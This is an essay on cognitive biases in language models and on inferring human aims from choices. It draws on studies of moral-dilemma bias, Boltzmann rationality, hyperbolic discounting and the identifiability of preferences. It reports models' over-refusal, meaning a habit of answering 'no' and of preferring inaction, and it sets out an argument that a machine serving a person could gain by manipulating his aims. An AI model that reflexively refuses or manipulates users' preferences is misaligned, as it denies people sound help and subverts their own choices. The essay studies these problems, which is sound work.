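Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 with people on moral dilemmas. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the main figures. In dilemmas about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing.

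The models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. Someone might ask whether she should leave a meeting to help her roommate, or whether she should stay instead of helping. A model that answers "no" to both advises her against both of her options. Reversing the question moved people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

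A model scores well on this test mainly by being consistent, and the human answers show how much inconsistency is normal. A model with no gap would do better than people do. Saying "no" to both questions is the clearer error of the two biases, because no moral view supports it. A preference for doing nothing could express the view, which some people hold, that causing harm is worse than allowing it. Cheung and colleagues suspect that companies introduce or strengthen the biases when they train models to be good chatbots.

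Details of how such tests are presented can easily distort their results. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that changing the options' labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral choices. They conclude that earlier claims about how closely models agree with people don't hold up. A model may match the majority only because the majority's answer happened to have a label the model tends to choose.

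Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) used both standards in *Behavioral Economics of AI*. They gave twelve models classic psychology questions and sorted each answer as rational, human-like or neither. An answer counted as rational if it followed expected utility theory on a question about preferences, or the laws of probability on a question about beliefs. The table shows two of the four model families.

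| Version | Claude: human-like answers to 6 preference questions | Gemini: rational answers to 10 belief questions |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 1 (Claude 2) | 2 (Gemini 1.0 Pro) |
| Newer, small | 3 (Claude 3 Haiku) | 5 (Gemini 1.5 Flash) |
| Newer, large | 4 (Claude 3 Opus) | 10 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |

As the models grew, their answers about beliefs became more accurate and their answers about preferences became more like people's. Two tasks from experimental economics showed the same pattern. Larger models forecast a random series more accurately, but their choices about how much to invest in a stock depended more on how visually prominent its price movements were, as people's choices do.

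Whether the larger models improved on the preference questions depends on the standard used to judge them. Bini and colleagues count the human answers as irrational, which sometimes requires assuming that only final wealth matters. For example, they say that people clearly violate expected utility theory if their choices ignore an initial payment and depend only on the gain or loss that follows. But such people could have coherent preferences over gains and losses.

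Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human ratings makes models' preference answers more human, but they didn't test this. Telling a model to think as a rational investor who uses expected utility made its answers only modestly more rational. The paper dates from January 2026, but the models it tested are several generations old, so the trend may not have continued.

Even if developers could remove these biases, they would have to decide whether to do so. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, argue that a correction is never neutral, because someone has to choose what replaces the bias. The disease problem supports this argument, since a developer who removes the framing effect has to make the system either cautious or willing to gamble. Dentella and colleagues suggest that developers might keep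 the biases that work well in practice, but acknowledge that "working well" also depends on someone's values. Their argument is weaker for the habit of saying "no", because making the two answers agree removes nothing that anyone could want to keep.

### Working back from choices to aims

When human choices serve as evidence, the usual starting point is to assume that people mostly choose what is better for them and sometimes slip. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common version, called Boltzmann rationality. For two options it gives:

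chance of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × gap))

The gap is the utility of A minus the utility of B, and β measures how reliably the person chooses the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows, her probability of choosing the better option approaches 1. If we set β to 1 and see her choose A 90% of the time, we can infer a gap of about 2.2.

The formula allows for noise but not for bias. A man who wants to give up smoking may still light a cigarette 90% of the times he could. The formula then implies that he prefers smoking by 2.2 units, and a longer record of his behaviour would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

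Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, instead put the bias into the model. They focused on false beliefs and on hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes soonest. Their formula divides a benefit that is d steps away by 1 + k × d, where k is the strength of the tendency. With k = 1 and steps of one day, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, which counts as $55. But $110 in 31 days, which counts as $3.44, beats $100 in 30 days, which counts as $3.23.

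In their examples, someone walks past a doughnut shop on the way to lunch at a vegetarian café. To see how the reversal happens, suppose a doughnut gives her 8 units of pleasure at once and 6 units of regret one step later, while the café gives her 4 units of pleasure at once and 4 more one step later. The doughnut shop is three steps from her starting point and the café is five.

| How she values them | Doughnut shop | Café |
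|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| At the door of the doughnut shop | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| Without discounting | 2 | 8 |

A woman sets out for a café, but her route passes a doughnut shop and she stops to eat a doughnut instead. If she had foreseen the temptation, she might have taken a longer route that avoided the shop. Either route is evidence that she values the café more than the doughnut, even though she never reaches the café on the shorter one.

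One test gave the program three trips, two ending at the doughnut shop and one at the café by the longer route. The program put the probability that the walker preferred the café at 59%. A version without the bias inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the café trip as a random slip. Fifty people saw the same three trips, and 54% thought she preferred the café.

That figure has a margin of error of seven points, so it is compatible with an even split. The walker was also fictional, so there was no real preference to check the answer against. Evans and colleagues used people's guesses as the standard but say the field needs a better one.

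The program can also misidentify the kind of error. If a noodle shop on the longer route is closed, the walker may have gone that way thinking it was open, then settled for the café. People who saw a single trip and knew nothing about the walker explained it by false beliefs or simple preferences more often than by temptation.

### Why behaviour can't separate aims from errors

Evans and colleagues decided in advance which errors a person could make. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a machine could learn without such a decision. They model a person as a reward function R, which measures how good each action is for her, and a planner, which turns R into behaviour. The planner contains all her rationality and biases. A machine observes only the behaviour and has to infer both R and the planner from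 it.

Take a poker player, Alice, who can call or fold, and suppose that R gives calling a value of 1 and folding a value of −1. She calls. At least three accounts fit:

| Account of Alice | Value of calling | Value of folding | Her rule | She |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect maximiser of R | 1 | −1 | Take the highest | Calls |
| Perfect minimiser, assigned −R | −1 | 1 | Take the lowest | Calls |
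| No aims at all | 0 | 0 | Call, whatever the values | Calls |

Watching Alice play more hands doesn't show which account is right, because reversing both her values and her decision rule leaves every choice the same. In the Boltzmann formula, likewise, a β of 1 with a gap of 2.2 gives the same predictions as a β of −1 with a gap of −2.2. But the difference matters to Alice, because a machine playing for her and trying to give her what she wants would call if it used the first account and fold if it used the second.

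Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, the second account can't be dismissed as needlessly complicated. Turning the first account into the second takes only two minus signs, so the two are about equally simple in any reasonable programming language.

Absurd accounts may even be simpler than the true one. "She has no aims and just does this" needs little more than a description of her behaviour, while a sensible account also has to include the size of each of her biases. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include many such details. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim about simplicity as a conjecture,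 since nobody can write down the true account and measure how complex it is. The result about the two minus signs doesn't depend on this claim.

### Ways out

People often agree when they guess each other's aims, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and their result means that a machine also needs some to infer people's aims.

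The simplest assumption is that people choose the better option more often than not, which makes β positive and rules out the perfect minimiser, but it gives the wrong answer about the smoker. A programmer could add a list of known biases, as Evans and colleagues did with two biases, but any bias missing from the list would look like a preference.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming, as Lieder and Griffiths do, that people make good use of limited time and attention. The machine would then expect shortcuts rather than arbitrary errors, and give more weight to choices that people had thought about longer. Zhi-Xuan's group thinks this may avoid the problem of the two minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann, however, consider the approach extremely difficult in practice. They also object that explaining biases as good solutions for our ancestors' surroundings treats human goals as if they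 were roughly evolution's goals.

We could also ask Alice why she called. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that she is attracted to her opponent, Bob, and may want to flatter him by letting him win. If she wants money, she may have called because her cards are strong. If she wants Bob to win, she may have called because he seems confident, which suggests that his cards are stronger. Her answer would help us choose between these explanations, as would watching her play a hand in which she already knows his cards.

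But her words are evidence only if she knows her reasons and reports them honestly, and the hand with known cards is informative only if she tries to get what she wants. Examining how she reaches her decisions would also help if we could tell whether she was assessing the cards or Bob. To do that in a person, we would first have to know what the activity in her brain represented.

Another option is to let people revise their choices after reflection. This works well for the paired gambles but less well for the Allais choices. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. They also cite evidence that the order of questions can change how people judge their own values. A machine could present the arguments in different orders and, if someone's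 view depends on the order, not yet treat that view as what she wants.

A machine that chooses the arguments could also steer the result. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even a machine trying to serve a person's aims can have a reason to change them. Suppose it can either leave a man alone, which is worth 10 by his present aims, or manipulate him into wanting something easy to provide, which is worth 9.5 by his present aims and 100 by the new ones. If the machine assigns only a 1% chance to the new aims being the ones that count, manipulation has an expected value of 0.99 × 9.5 + 0.01 × 100 = 10.4. This is more than 10, so the machine manipulates him. Preventing this requires a further assumption about which changes of mind are legitimate. The tests for improvable choices can't supply that assumption, because they take a person's aims as given.

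### Dropping preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers should stop treating preference satisfaction as the goal, partly because people construct their preferences from values such as honesty, beauty or health. A ranking of two options doesn't record why someone prefers one, so a machine given only the ranking may predict badly what that person would prefer among options they have never faced.

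Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people can't always rank their options. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy where she risks poverty and moving to a richer country without political freedom. They propose modelling such a decision in three stages. She evaluates each country by each of her values, weighs the values against one another as far as she can, and then decides. The second stage may leave the countries unranked, which a single utility function doesn't allow.

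Preferences also change over time and with context, and different people's preferences conflict. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that the usual training methods capture people's judgements as they were when collected, while users and the world keep changing.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing preferences with standards that suit a system's social role, such as that of a good assistant. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these standards. On this view, a rater who compares two answers is judging which better meets a standard, not reporting what she wants, and her judgement can be wrong. If the standard for an assistant includes correcting false beliefs, a flattering answer that leaves one uncorrected fails, however much the user likes it. Developers then have a reason to reject biased ratings, which they would lack if the ratings defined success.

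The proposal still depends on human judgement. People would have to agree on the standards, and the wording of a proposed standard could sway them as wording sways other choices. Raters would also have to judge whether an answer met the standard, and they could mistake a persuasive answer for a correct one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their case as a research agenda and don't claim it is decisive.

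It also doesn't avoid the problem of inferring aims, since Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves say that judging whether an action is helpful involves estimating the goals of the person it is meant to help. In the disease problem, a good adviser could tell an official both how many people each programme might save and how many might die, and leave the choice to her. If she then asks which programme to choose, the adviser has to know how she weighs saving 200 people for certain against a one-third chance of saving 600. The answer she would have given under either wording alone is a poor guide to that.
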